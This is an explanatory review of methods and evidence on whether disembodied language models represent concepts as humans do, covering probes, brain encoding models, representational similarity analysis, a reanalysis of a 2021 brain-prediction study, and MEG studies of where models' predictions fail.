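# Do AI models without bodies, trained on human data, represent the world as people do?

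## What "human-like representation" means and how it is measured

Large language models are neural networks that learn to predict the next word in human-written text. They answer questions about flowers, tools, colours and feelings much as a person would. Cognitive scientists, neuroscientists and AI researchers want to know whether the processes inside these models also resemble those inside a person.

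A person learns what a rose is by seeing one, smelling it and getting pricked, while a language model learns "rose" from sentences in gardening advice, love poems and complaints about thorns. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) draw much the same contrast, using flowers in general, and ask how much can be learned from language alone.

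A representation is an internal state that carries information about something and that the system uses. Tree rings carry information about past summers, but they are not representations in this sense because the tree does not use that information. *Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) similarly describes neural activity as representing content in order to support successful behaviour.

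An artificial network's internal states are patterns of activations, the numbers its units output as they process an input. Each layer produces a long list of these numbers for a given word or picture. Researchers treat the list as coordinates, so "rose" becomes a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. They can describe activity in a brain region the same way, with one dimension for each neuron.

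A disembodied model has no living body to maintain and learns from recorded data rather than from its own bodily activity. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, call GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 "disembodied learners", even though GPT-4 was trained on images as well as text. Today's leading models also take in images, and they act through software by running code, searching the web and operating other programs. They still lack a body that can bleed, go hungry or die, and the history of movement and sensation that comes with having one.

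### Four kinds of likeness

The claim that a model represents roses as people do could mean that a researcher can read the same information out of the model, for instance that roses smell sweet. It could mean that the model treats the same things as similar, with roses near tulips and far from hammers. It could mean that the model brings up the same knowledge without being asked about it specifically. Many people mention scent or thorns when asked what a rose is like, but a model might get the scent right only when asked about it. Or it could mean that the representation plays the same causal role in behaviour, so that changing it would change what the system says and does much as a corresponding change would in a person.

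Language models seem to contain information about the sensations, feelings and social situations that people associate with abstract concepts, but they do not draw on it as people do. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated two cognitive science experiments in which people list the properties of abstract concepts. People's lists are rich in sensations, feelings and social situations. The paper found a large and consistent gap between this pattern and the answers of 21 language models. It also found internal features related to these dimensions in Google's Gemma models, and it cites earlier work in which language models asked to rate words came close to human ratings.

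### Reading information out

The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier or regression that tests whether information can be read from a network's activations. To probe for scent, a researcher could collect a model's activations for a thousand nouns, label each noun as fragrant or not, train a linear classifier on most of them and test it on the rest. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that probing flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers asked whether a layer's activations revealed such things as parts of speech or sentence length.

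A high probe score is weaker evidence than it looks. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews studies in which probes did fairly well even on random features. A probe can also memorise which word has which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the usual safeguard, called a control task. Researchers give words random labels and train the same kind of probe on them. If the probe does nearly as well on random labels as on real ones, researchers can conclude little about the network from its success.

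A probe tests for a property the researcher has chosen, whereas an encoding model is a regression that predicts recorded brain activity from the activations the same stimulus produces in a network. *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework* (Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant, 2025) describes the procedure for fMRI, which tracks blood oxygen in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. People watch a film or listen to a story in the scanner. The researchers extract features from the same material, in the cases relevant here by running it through a network and recording the activations. For each voxel, they then fit weights *w* so that the weighted sum of the activations, *Xw*, is close to the measured response *y*.

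A regression on thousands of activations can fit almost anything, including noise. To guard against this, researchers use ridge regression, which minimises ‖*y* − *Xw*‖² + λ‖*w*‖², where the second term penalises large weights, and they score the predictions on held-out test data. In *High-level visual representations in the human brain*, for example, the researchers gave a language model called MPNet a description of each image and used the 768 numbers it produced to predict the brain activity of eight people looking at the images. They set aside 515 images for the test and correlated predicted with measured activity in each voxel.

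Even a perfect model would not get a perfect score, because the brain's measured response to a picture varies from one showing to the next while the model's prediction stays the same. A model can explain only the part of the variance that repeats across showings. That part sets the noise ceiling, the highest score any model could reach on the data. If 40% of a voxel's variance repeats, a model that explains 20% of the total variance has reached half the ceiling. Many papers report the fraction of the ceiling instead of the raw score, so a model that scores 100% can still leave most of the measured variance unexplained.

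According to Dupré la Tour and colleagues, a good encoding score shows that some of the information in the network's features is also present in that part of the brain. Two systems can share information and do quite different things with it, so the score doesn't show that the brain works the way the network does. *Computational Language Modeling and the Promise of In Silico Experimentation* gives the standard example of a mistaken inference from such a score, which is to conclude that the brain works by predicting the next word because features from a network that does so also predict brain activity well.

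The tests can also be too easy. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 vision models with fMRI recordings of ten people watching three-second video clips. The models near the top included one that learns from video by filling in missing parts, one that matches pictures to captions, and one that reconstructs scenes in three dimensions. With regression, the best models predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain did. A stricter test checked whether a model that matched one visual region also reproduced that region's pattern of similarities to all the other regions. This pattern is very stable from person to person, but even top-ranked models often failed to reproduce it.

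### Comparing distances

Regression scores are also hard to interpret. *Vision-Language Models Align with Human Neural Representations in Concept Processing* (2024) points out that fitted mappings usually give higher scores, but it is hard to tell how much of the score comes from the model's own features and how much from the fitting. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) avoids the fitting by comparing representational geometries. A system's geometry is the pattern of distances between its representations, which shows which items the system represents as similar. The researcher builds a table of distances between every pair of items for each system, then correlates the two tables. RSA doesn't require matching network units to neurons, and it works just as well on distances that come from people's judgements.

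Take three items: a hammer, a saw and a rose. The distances below are invented.

| Pair | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| hammer–saw | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| hammer–rose | 5 | 9 | 3 |
| saw–rose | 4 | 8 | 2 |

The scales differ from system to system, so researchers often compare only the order of the distances, using Spearman's rank correlation. From the top of the table to the bottom, the human distances rank 1, 3 and 2. Model A's ranks are the same, so its correlation with the human distances is 1. Model B's ranks are 3, 2 and 1. The formula is ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference in rank for each pair and *n* is the number of pairs. The differences for model B are 2, 1 and 1 (ignoring sign), their squares add up to 6, and ρ = 1 − 36/24 = −0.5. Unlike people, model B puts the saw closer to the rose than to the hammer.

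Three pairs have only six possible orders, so a model with random distances would get a perfect score one time in six. Real studies use far more items, and 100 items give 4,950 pairs.

Model A could get its perfect score from features no person uses, a deeper problem that adding more items does not solve. For example, its distances might reflect how often two words appear in the same hardware catalogue. Hammers and saws would then be close together and roses far away, as they are for people, but for a reason unrelated to how people think of hammers.

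Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, show that two systems can have similar geometries even when they work differently. They simulated two systems whose workings were fully known, one that based similarity on the straight-line distance between inputs and one that based it on the angle between them. The two geometries correlated highly on a set of birds and bicycles, but the correlation was low on dogs and aeroplanes, even though neither system had changed. The researchers call the misleading agreement a "mimic effect".

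Something similar happens with real data. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) found a correlation of 0.55 between the similarity tables of people and of VGG-16, an image-recognition network. They also found that people's judgements depended mostly on what a thing is, such as whether it is food, while the network's depended more on how it looks, such as whether it is round or green.

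A low RSA score can also mislead. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) argues that two networks with the same function can have very different distance tables, because activity that is irrelevant to the task can dominate the comparison. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) finds that, in a simple class of networks, other constraints must force the networks into a single geometry before RSA can reliably show whether they have the same function. RSA is a good measure of whether two systems treat the same things as similar, but it gives little evidence of why they do.

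### Changing a representation to see what it does

To learn whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change its activations. In steering, they add a direction to the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes. If *h* is the list of activations and *v* is a direction that seems to stand for scent, they replace *h* with *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength. A model writing about gravel should then start to describe how the gravel smells. If it doesn't, the probe that found *v* may have detected information that plays no part in the output. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) gives this possibility as the reason for going beyond probes. In ablation, the opposite operation, researchers remove a direction and check what the model can no longer do.

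Both operations need good candidates for *v*, which can come from probes or sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder approximates a network's activations *h* as a sum of many feature directions, *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …, in which most of the strengths *f* are zero for any given input. Researchers don't have to decide beforehand what features to look for. They label each feature after inspecting the inputs that activate it most strongly, but these labels are still interpretations. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) notes that in recent evaluations, these features did not consistently beat simple linear methods at probing tasks.

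What a probe detects can differ widely from what a model uses. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe that separates true from false statements in one of Google's Gemma models when the model had been told to answer deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into features, then ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer was to it. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped the model's answer on 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many features the researchers removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The study covers one model and one task, but it is a reason to be cautious about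 any claim that rests on a probe alone.

Nobody can edit a healthy person's brain activity with this precision, so researchers have to use behaviour to test whether a representation plays the same causal role in models and people. For example, they can test whether strengthening something like fear in a model shifts its choices in the same direction that fear shifts a person's.

### Three expectations

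Researchers expect different results from these measurements. Some expect models and people to arrive at similar representations, because any system that predicts the world well must capture the properties of things like roses and hammers, whatever its senses. The Platonic representation hypothesis is a strong version of this idea. If it is right, more capable models will represent the world more as people do, and models trained on text will come to resemble models trained on pictures. It should not matter much whether people made the data.

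Others attribute the likeness to the training data. People who have smelled and touched roses wrote the sentences about them, so those sentences already reflect bodily experience. Xu and colleagues mention the suggestion that language can act as a surrogate body for a model, much as blind people learn a great deal about colour from talk. On this view, the likeness should be strong for things people often write about and weaker for things they do without putting them into words, such as shifting their weight on a staircase. A model trained on data that people had no part in producing should look less human, however capable it was.

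The remaining expectation is that some knowledge requires a body of one's own. It comes from embodied cognition, a family of views on which thought depends on the body and its activity as well as the brain. Researchers often discuss the issue in terms of grounding, the connection between a symbol or representation and what it is about in the world. *Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language Similarly?* describes one proposal for how people ground language, called "embodied simulation". On this proposal, understanding a sentence about picking a rose partly consists of reactivating the sensations, movements and feelings of picking one.

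Milano and Nolfi (2026), in *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations*, explain that a strict version would imply that models trained on text, on captioned pictures and on action should end up with fundamentally incompatible geometries. A milder version predicts a gap in sensorimotor knowledge (knowledge of the senses and bodily movement) that more text will not close. Enactivism, which traces minds to a living being's activity in keeping itself alive, goes further, and many enactivists would deny that any match between internal representations could settle the question.

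A model might represent things as people do because the world forces representations to converge, or because human data carries a human imprint. These explanations are hard to tell apart with current models, because people wrote, photographed or selected nearly all the training data. Either one would lead us to expect a text model to match people on roses. More informative cases are those where the human body, rather than the thing itself, shapes how people see it, and those where people know something well but rarely say it.

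## Predicting brain activity from language models: the 2021 result and its reanalysis

The most cited evidence that language models process language as people do is *The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021). The study used the activations of 43 language models to predict the brain activity of people who were reading or listening. The best model, which had learned from text alone, came close to the noise ceiling on two of three datasets. Taken at face value, this result suggests that text is enough to give a system without a body the representations a human brain uses to understand sentences.

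Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the 2021 study's recordings in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains can emerge*. They traced much of the original result to how the study had divided its data and to simple properties of the sentences, such as their length. Idan Blank is an author of both papers.

### The 2021 study

The simplest of the 43 models were static word vectors such as GloVe, which give each word one list of numbers, so "rose" gets the same list in "a red rose" and "prices rose". The others were contextual models, in which a word's activations depend on the words around it. Most of these were transformers, the kind of network used in today's language models.

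The brain data came from three earlier experiments. In one, people in an fMRI scanner read short passages a sentence at a time. In another, people read separate sentences word by word while electrodes on the surface of the brain recorded its activity. In the third, people in a scanner listened to stories about five minutes long. Schrimpf and colleagues focused on the language network, the regions that respond more strongly to sentences than to strings of made-up words.

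GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI transformer with 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable weights), did best overall. It scored close to 100% on the passages and the separate sentences, and 32% on the stories. Each score is a correlation divided by the noise ceiling. For the passages that ceiling was only 0.32, so a score of 100% meant explaining about a tenth of the total variance.

Schrimpf and colleagues based their main claim, that the brain's language system is itself optimised for prediction, on a comparison across models. Models that were better at predicting the next word of Wikipedia articles also tended to be better at predicting brain activity (r = 0.44, averaged over the three datasets). Skill at other language tasks, such as judging grammar or whether one sentence follows from another, showed no such relationship.

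They also tested the networks before training, when the weights are random. Untrained GPT-2 XL averaged about 51% across the datasets, while random word vectors of the same size stayed below 15%. The researchers took this as a sign that the transformer's design already makes its processing somewhat brain-like. If so, some of the likeness between models and brains does not come from human text, since an untrained network has seen no human data.

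### Shuffled and contiguous splits

Most researchers test encoding models with contiguous splits, which hold out a whole stretch of the recording, such as an entire passage. The 2021 study used shuffled splits, which pick test items without regard to when they occurred. The second sentence of a passage could therefore be in the test set while the first and third were in the training set.

This is a problem because brain responses close together in time resemble each other, partly for reasons unrelated to the sentences. A regression can do well on the second sentence by predicting something between the responses to the first and the third.

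To find out how much this mattered, Hadidi and colleagues built a baseline that contains no language, only information about which items were close together in time. It starts by giving every sentence a coordinate of its own, then blurs the values within each passage so that neighbours overlap. For two passages of three sentences, A and B, the result might look like this (the numbers are invented):

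| Sentence | a1 | a2 | a3 | b1 | b2 | b3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| B2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| B3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Suppose a shuffled split puts A2 in the test set. The regression fits weights for a1, a2 and a3 to the brain's responses to A1 and A3, and predicts a response to A2 close to the average of those two. A contiguous split holds out all of passage A, so columns a1 to a3 are zero in every training row. The regression then has no data to fit their weights, and it makes the same prediction for A1, A2 and A3. A constant prediction doesn't track how the real responses vary, so the baseline scores zero.

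With shuffled splits, the baseline predicted brain activity about as well as GPT-2 XL, or better, on all three datasets. The 2021 study had fitted its regressions without a ridge penalty, which puts a network with 1,600 activations per layer at a disadvantage when fitted to only a few hundred sentences. Adding the penalty narrowed the gap on the passages, but GPT-2 XL still did not significantly beat the baseline on any dataset.

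Two predictors can score equally well while explaining different parts of the data, so the researchers also measured the overlap. For example, if GPT-2 XL alone explained 10% of the variance, the baseline 12%, and the two together 14%, GPT-2 XL would add 2 points to the baseline's 12. The baseline would cover the other 8 of GPT-2 XL's 10 points, or 80%. In the real data, the baseline covered over 80% of what GPT-2 XL explained for the passages (10 participants), over 50% for the separate sentences (5 participants) and nearly 100% for the stories (5 participants).

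Sentences in the same passage share a topic as well as a moment in time, and Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge that some of what their baseline predicts is probably linguistic. The 80% of the apparent match on the passages that the baseline accounts for is therefore probably not all noise, but shuffled splits make it impossible to separate the linguistic part from the noise in these datasets.

### What changed with contiguous splits

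GPT-2 XL's scores fell when the researchers switched to contiguous splits, but they stayed significantly above the baseline's score of zero on all three datasets. Its activations therefore contain some information about how a brain will respond to a passage that wasn't used to fit the regression.

The conclusions about which models and layers are most brain-like held up less well. On the passages, the early and late layers of GPT-2 XL scored best with shuffled splits, but the middle layers scored best with contiguous splits. Across the model's 48 layers, the correlation between the two sets of scores was between −0.60 and −0.86, depending on how the researchers summarised a sentence's activations. The ranking also tended to reverse for the stories, though not for the separate sentences. Many studies that use these datasets analyse only the best-scoring layer, so the choice of split could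 determine which layer they analyse.

Schrimpf and colleagues also found that models like GPT-2, which read from left to right, predicted brain activity better than models that fill in missing words using the text on both sides. This seemed to fit the idea that the brain predicts what comes next. Hadidi and colleagues compared 45 models, 36 of them from the original study, and found no consistent advantage for left-to-right models under contiguous splits.

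Part of the original advantage also came from how the 2021 study summarized a model's activations for each sentence. A scanner records one response per sentence, but a model produces activations for every word or piece of a word. The study kept only the activations for the last piece, which in the passages was always a full stop. With that method, left-to-right transformers significantly outperformed the others in 51% of pairwise comparisons on the passages, even with contiguous splits. Averaging or adding up the activations over the whole sentence reduced the figure to below 10%.

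The reanalysis also did not support the link between how well a model predicts the next word and how well it predicts brain activity. The correlation was significant only when the comparison included static word vectors, which do both poorly. Among contextual models alone, it was not significant on any dataset. The reanalysis did replicate the finding that contextual models consistently predict brain activity better than static vectors.

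### Position, word rate and untrained networks

Even that gap might have little to do with understanding words in context. Hadidi and colleagues tested a second baseline, this time with contiguous splits. It used only an item's position in its passage, sentence or story and, where length varied, the number of words in the item. This baseline matched the static vectors on the passages, rivalled the contextual models on the separate sentences and outperformed them on the stories.

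For the passages, position and word count combined with GloVe vectors accounted for over 85% of the variance that GPT-2 XL explained. Position and word count alone accounted for over 80% for the separate sentences and nearly all for the stories. Adding GPT-2 XL to these simple features significantly improved predictions in only about 3.4% of voxels for the passages, 4.7% of electrodes for the sentences and none of the brain regions for the stories. Three other language models gave similar results.

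The same baseline accounted for more than 98% of what untrained GPT-2 XL explained. An earlier version of the paper, *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024), explains how a network with random weights can carry information about a sentence's position and length. GPT-2 adds a vector to each word to mark its place in the text. These vectors are random before training, but they are the same for every passage, so sentences in the same place get similar activations. The network also applies a function that turns inputs averaging zero into outputs with a positive average. Each word therefore adds a small positive amount, and the total over a sentence grows with the number of words.

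This undoes the 2021 argument that the transformer's design is itself brain-like. On these datasets, the untrained network predicts brain activity because it encodes each sentence's length and position, information that a simple counter could also provide.

The case against the trained network is weaker, because position can coincide with real language processing. Activity at many of the electrodes rises from word to word through a sentence, and the researchers who first reported this took it to reflect the building of meaning. Many of the passages also present their information in the same order. A baseline that uses only position will therefore predict activity from any real language processing that follows these patterns. The small datasets also make it easier for a large network to overfit, which favours simple baselines. GPT-2 XL explained so little of the variance in the story data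 that the figure of nearly 100% is unstable.

### How far the criticism reaches

Hadidi and colleagues limit their conclusions to the three datasets and write that "many studies in the field avoid these pitfalls". Of the 28 language studies they reviewed that used other brain data, only one had shuffled its splits. Position has received less attention as a confound, even in studies that control for other confounds.

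In *Open review of Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues* (2025), the neuroscientist Samuel Nastase calls the preprint "unequivocally correct" about certain methodological missteps, but warns readers not to reject encoding models altogether because of them. Nastase uses encoding models in research and so has a stake in the method, though anyone can check the specific points behind the warning.

Nastase argues that the datasets are small and odd, with isolated sentences or short passages, while other groups now use hours of natural speech. Nastase also questions the choice of brain regions. The language network consists of regions that respond strongly to sentences in general, but an encoding model needs regions whose response varies from one sentence to the next, and many of those lie outside the network. Nastase also points to studies with proper splits that do find a link between how well models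 predict the next word and how well they predict brain activity, including one with about 100 people in each of two kinds of recording.

Hadidi and colleagues describe the wider literature on that link as mixed but leaning positive. Antonello and Huth found the link in people who had each listened to five hours of stories. They suggest that it arises because networks that are good at predicting words also learn features useful for many other purposes.

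### Model size and training

Larger models generally predict brain activity better. In *Scale matters*, Zhuoqiao Hong and colleagues compared how well models with 82 million to 70 billion parameters predicted electrode recordings from people listening to a 30-minute story. Prediction improved roughly with the logarithm of model size, then levelled off at around 7 billion parameters. According to Nastase, a co-author, the study split its data into contiguous blocks for training and testing.

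It also compared the models with several baselines. A small trained model predicted brain activity better than an untrained version of itself at every layer. Contextual models did better than both GloVe's fixed word vectors and a set of features describing the words' sounds, grammatical roles and frequency. The models' success on this recording is therefore hard to attribute only to word sounds or fixed word meanings, though these baselines don't control for position in the story.

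Gao, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing alignment of large language models with language processing in the human brain*, found a similar trend in 50 people who read five science articles in a scanner. They used the models' attention weights, which set how much each word draws on each earlier word, rather than the activations for each word. After removing some patterns common to all the models, such as heavy attention to the previous word, they found that the fit to brain activity, and to the jumps readers' eyes made back to earlier words, improved as models grew from 774 million to 65 billion parameters. Larger models also predicted brain activity better in people listening to a Chinese audiobook.

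Some of this advantage may arise because larger models give the regression more numbers to work with. In Gao and colleagues' study, the number of attention patterns per layer rose with model size, from 20 to 64. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 fMRI studies and found that most of the evidence favoured larger models. But it also describes an experiment in which Lin and colleagues controlled for dimensions by comparing trained models with untrained ones of the same dimensions, and the benefit of size shrank or even reversed. When Hong and colleagues compressed every model's activations to the same number of dimensions, larger models still predicted better. The two studies used different recordings, and part of Lin and colleagues' data came from the disputed passages. I would therefore give more weight to Hong and colleagues' electrode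 result, though it rests on a single story.

Training a model to follow instructions, the step that turns a text predictor into an assistant, has a less certain effect. Gao and colleagues found that this training made no difference to how well models of the same size predicted brain activity during reading. López-Cardona and colleagues cite an earlier study that reported an average gain of 6%, but Hadidi and colleagues list that study among those that used shuffled splits. Another study in the review, of people listening to *The Little Prince*, also found a gain.

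López-Cardona and colleagues interpret the effect of model size as support for the Platonic representation hypothesis, the idea that the world itself makes representations converge. But larger models are also better at picking up whatever people put into their writing, so both explanations imply that larger models should predict brain activity better.

### Does the model have to learn from human language?

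A more direct way to separate them is to change the model's training data. Parra (2025), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, did this with three transformers trained to fill in missing parts of protein sequences. Text models learn much the same task with words. Parra gave both kinds of model the sentences from one of the passage experiments and used their activations to predict the brain activity of six readers. On a scale where 1 is the noise ceiling, the protein models scored 0.03 or less and the text models scored from 0.23 to 0.65.

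Parra concludes that exposure to language is critical. The result does suggest that the architecture and the learning task are not enough by themselves. But the data come from 243 of the disputed sentences, and the paper does not control for sentence length or report whether its data splits kept whole passages together. Removing word-position information from the text models lowered their scores by as much as 0.4, as one would expect if position explains part of the match.

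The comparison with a protein model also can't show that the training text has to come from people. A protein model isn't trained on English, so it would fail to extract the topic of a sentence whatever the source of its data. A fairer test would use a model that had learned about flowers and hammers from data people had no part in making, but nobody has such a model that can also read.

Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, doubts that prediction scores could settle the matter even with better data. Jia proposes four requirements for calling a model aligned with the brain. Its features must predict brain activity better than simple baselines and deliberately spoiled versions of the same features, such as time-shifted ones. Its pattern of matches across brain areas must resemble the pattern found when one brain recording is compared with another. Removing a particular kind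 of information from the model must worsen the predictions where theory implies it should. Finally, the model's match to the brain must be reasonably close to the match between brains.

Jia applied these tests to three sets of recordings, and no model passed any of them. Many results would have looked positive under looser rules. For example, the model's features beat the simple baselines in 196 of 414 comparisons, but in none of those did they also beat the best of the spoiled versions. The procedure could detect real structure, since repeated recordings from one of the datasets passed the test of matching patterns, and a signal that Jia planted in simulated data passed all four tests.

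The negative result is less general than it sounds, as Jia acknowledges. Of the 414 comparisons, 378 came from one of the three datasets. Only 35 of the 414 gave a positive correlation with brain activity even before any strict test was applied, so the model features Jia used were poor predictors. Hong and colleagues clearly predicted brain activity in what appear to be the same podcast recordings as another of the datasets, which suggests that the results depend a good deal on how Jia prepared the features or data. Jia makes a stronger case for using stricter tests than for the claim that language models would fail them.

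### From predicting a brain to working like one

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that even if a model passed every control on prediction, this would not show that it works as a brain does. They reconstruct the usual reasoning as follows: if a model correlates with human data, it does what humans do; this model correlates with human data; therefore it does what humans do.

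The conclusion follows from the premises, so any fault must lie in the premises. Guest and Martin argue that researchers don't really believe the "if" statement. If they did, they would have to accept that a model that fails to do what humans do cannot correlate with human data. Yet image-recognition networks that correlate well with human data will label a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after pixel changes that no person can see. Researchers who discover this try to improve the network rather than conclude that the correlation was never there.

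A more believable premise is the converse, that if a model did what humans do, it would correlate with human data. But with that premise, inferring likeness from correlation commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Rain makes the street wet, but a wet street doesn't prove that it rained, because someone may have washed it. Similarly, very different mechanisms can produce the same outputs from the same inputs.

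The best reply is that scientists rarely prove things in this way and don't need to. A wet street is still evidence of rain, and it is good evidence where people seldom wash streets. Guest and Martin themselves say in a footnote that they don't recommend deductive rules for problems of induction. Bayes' rule gives the inductive version:

odds of likeness after seeing the fit = odds before × P(fit | the model works like the brain) / P(fit | it works differently)

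A language model's fit to brain recordings is strong evidence that it works like a brain only if a model that worked differently would be unlikely to fit as well. Under shuffled splits, a baseline with no language in it fits as well as GPT-2 XL, so the 2021 score is very weak evidence. The recordings in *Scale matters* provide stronger evidence, because a trained contextual model fits them better than random weights, word sounds or fixed word vectors do. But those baselines are easy to beat, and a system that worked quite unlike a brain but tracked what each sentence was about might fit as well as the trained model.

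Schrimpf and colleagues made a version of this reply in their original paper. They called any single model "surely oversimplified and ultimately wrong" and rested their case on trends across many models. If models predict brain activity better as one property increases, but not as others do, that property is a good candidate for what the models and the brain share. This reasoning is sound and answers much of Guest and Martin's objection, although the trend Schrimpf and colleagues found did not hold up in the reanalysis of their data. The argument also requires models that differ in one respect at a time. Among the models researchers usually compare, size, amount of training text and skill at predicting words tend to increase together, so a rising curve isn't enough to show which of them matters.

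Two models that predict brain activity equally well on ordinary text may make very different predictions for particular sentences. Schrimpf and colleagues suggested scanning people as they read sentences chosen to make the predictions differ as much as possible, which could help distinguish between the models.

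## Which brain responses language models capture and which they miss

A single score for a whole recording doesn't show how well a language model predicts the brain's response to each sentence. If having no body limits what the model can represent, its predictions should be worst when people read about things like movement, touch and pain.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains*, looked for a pattern in the errors. They used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces outside the head. Unlike fMRI, MEG is fast enough to follow the response to a single word. Eight people read chapter 9 of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and four read chapter 10, one word every half second. One other participant listened to six personal stories from the storytelling platform The Moth.

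For each word, the researchers gave GPT-2 XL that word and the 19 before it. They predicted the MEG signal in 25-millisecond steps from the activations of the model's seventh layer, which worked best, and tested the predictions on contiguous blocks of text. The model predicted activity in language regions at about the times when those regions process words.

### Finding the worst-predicted sentences

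To score each word, Zhou and colleagues squared the difference between the predicted and measured signals at each sensor, then averaged over the set *S* of sensors that the model predicted better than chance:

error = (1/|*S*|) Σ (predicted − measured)²

They averaged the errors within each sentence and compared the 100 worst-predicted sentences with 100 well-predicted ones. Common features of such sentences are hard to spot by eye, so they used GPT-3 to generate descriptions, based on samples from both groups, that might fit the worst-predicted sentences better. They then used another language model, FLAN-T5-XXL, to rate how well each description fitted sentences held back for the test.

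For *Harry Potter*, two descriptions tied for first place, one about emotional intensity and one about complex grammar. Both scored 0.25, where 0 means the description fits the two groups equally well. Others in the top ten mentioned conflict, body language and characters interacting with their surroundings. Zhou and colleagues drew two themes from the list: social and emotional understanding, and physical common sense (knowledge of everyday objects and how they behave).

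The evidence for the physical theme is thin. In the *Harry Potter* list, it rests mainly on the descriptions about body language and surroundings, and the one about surroundings narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). Complex grammar scored as high as emotion but did not become a theme. The list for the Moth stories included emotional language and sensory details, but its only significant entry was about fiction or exaggeration.

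Ten people checked the *Harry Potter* descriptions by choosing which of two sentences, one from each group, fitted a description better. They picked the badly predicted sentence 53% of the time for the ten top-ranked descriptions and 49% of the time for the ten bottom-ranked. They also answered "equally true" less often for the top ten (17% against 23%). The overall difference between the two sets is significant (p = 0.024) but small, and one person gave 500 of the 1,400 answers.

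The error measure could also give emotional sentences larger errors even when the model captures them as well as other sentences. If the measured signal is 10 and the model predicts 8, the squared error is 4. If the signal is 5 and the model predicts 4, the squared error is only 1, although both predictions are 20% too low. Tense or emotional passages will therefore tend to have larger errors if they produce stronger brain responses.

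### Training on feelings and physical tasks

Zhou and colleagues suspected that GPT-2 XL predicted brain responses to these sentences badly because it represented feelings and physical things poorly. To test this, they trained two copies of it further. One copy learned from Social IQa, a set of about 33,000 multiple-choice questions on people's feelings and social situations, such as how someone would feel after bursting into tears at work. The other learned from PIQA, a set of about 16,000 questions on practical tasks, such as what to do with butter after boiling it. They then used both copies to predict the brain responses to *Harry Potter* again.

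| Training questions | When most sensors improved | When words on the same theme improved more than other words |
|---|---|---|
| Social IQa | 50–300 ms after the word appeared | 200–275 ms |
| PIQA | 50–275 ms | 150–225 ms |

The improvement came mostly while the brain was processing the words. Outside its time window, the copy trained on PIQA predicted the readings from almost every sensor worse than the original model did.

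The gains were also fairly specific to the training. The copy trained on social questions improved no more on physical words than on other words. The copy trained on PIQA improved slightly more on social words than on others, though not significantly, and PIQA contains some social questions, such as how to cheer up a sad friend. On average, neither copy predicted the text of other *Harry Potter* chapters better than the original did, so being better at predicting words in general doesn't explain the result.

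However, the raters in this test labelled words as "physical" if they referred to characters or objects, so the label covered both "Professor McGonagall" and "staircase". Some of the improvement on physical words may therefore have come from words for people.

### Does the gap come from lacking a body?

Embodied cognition predicts that a language model will have trouble with physical common sense, and plausibly with emotion too, since fear and anger involve the heart, gut and muscles. GPT-2 XL improved on both after training on more text, without gaining senses or physical experience. At least part of the gap therefore came from what the model had learned from text, or from how it had organised what it learned.

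The study measured improvement over the original model, not how much of the predictable brain signal remained unexplained, so the result doesn't show that text could close the whole gap. PIQA also tests practical knowledge that people can put into words. A model can learn that hot butter belongs in a jar without representing what it is like to burn a finger on it. People with bodies wrote the instructions that PIQA draws on, so the improvement fits the view that human text carries bodily experience into the model.

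GPT-2 XL is old and small by today's standards. Zhou and colleagues repeated the search for descriptions with Llama-2 7B, a 2023 Meta model with more than four times as many parameters. The top description was about action or movement, "such as running or tiptoeing", and most of the others concerned physical events, objects and places. The researchers noted the absence of social and emotional themes and suggested that Llama-2 might understand these better. Two of the ten descriptions still mentioned frightening situations and suspense, but neither was significant.

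We would expect this pattern if the likeness comes from human text, which is full of feelings but seldom describes how people tiptoe. But this is one comparison between two models on two chapters of one book, and something other than the amount each model had learned could explain the difference.

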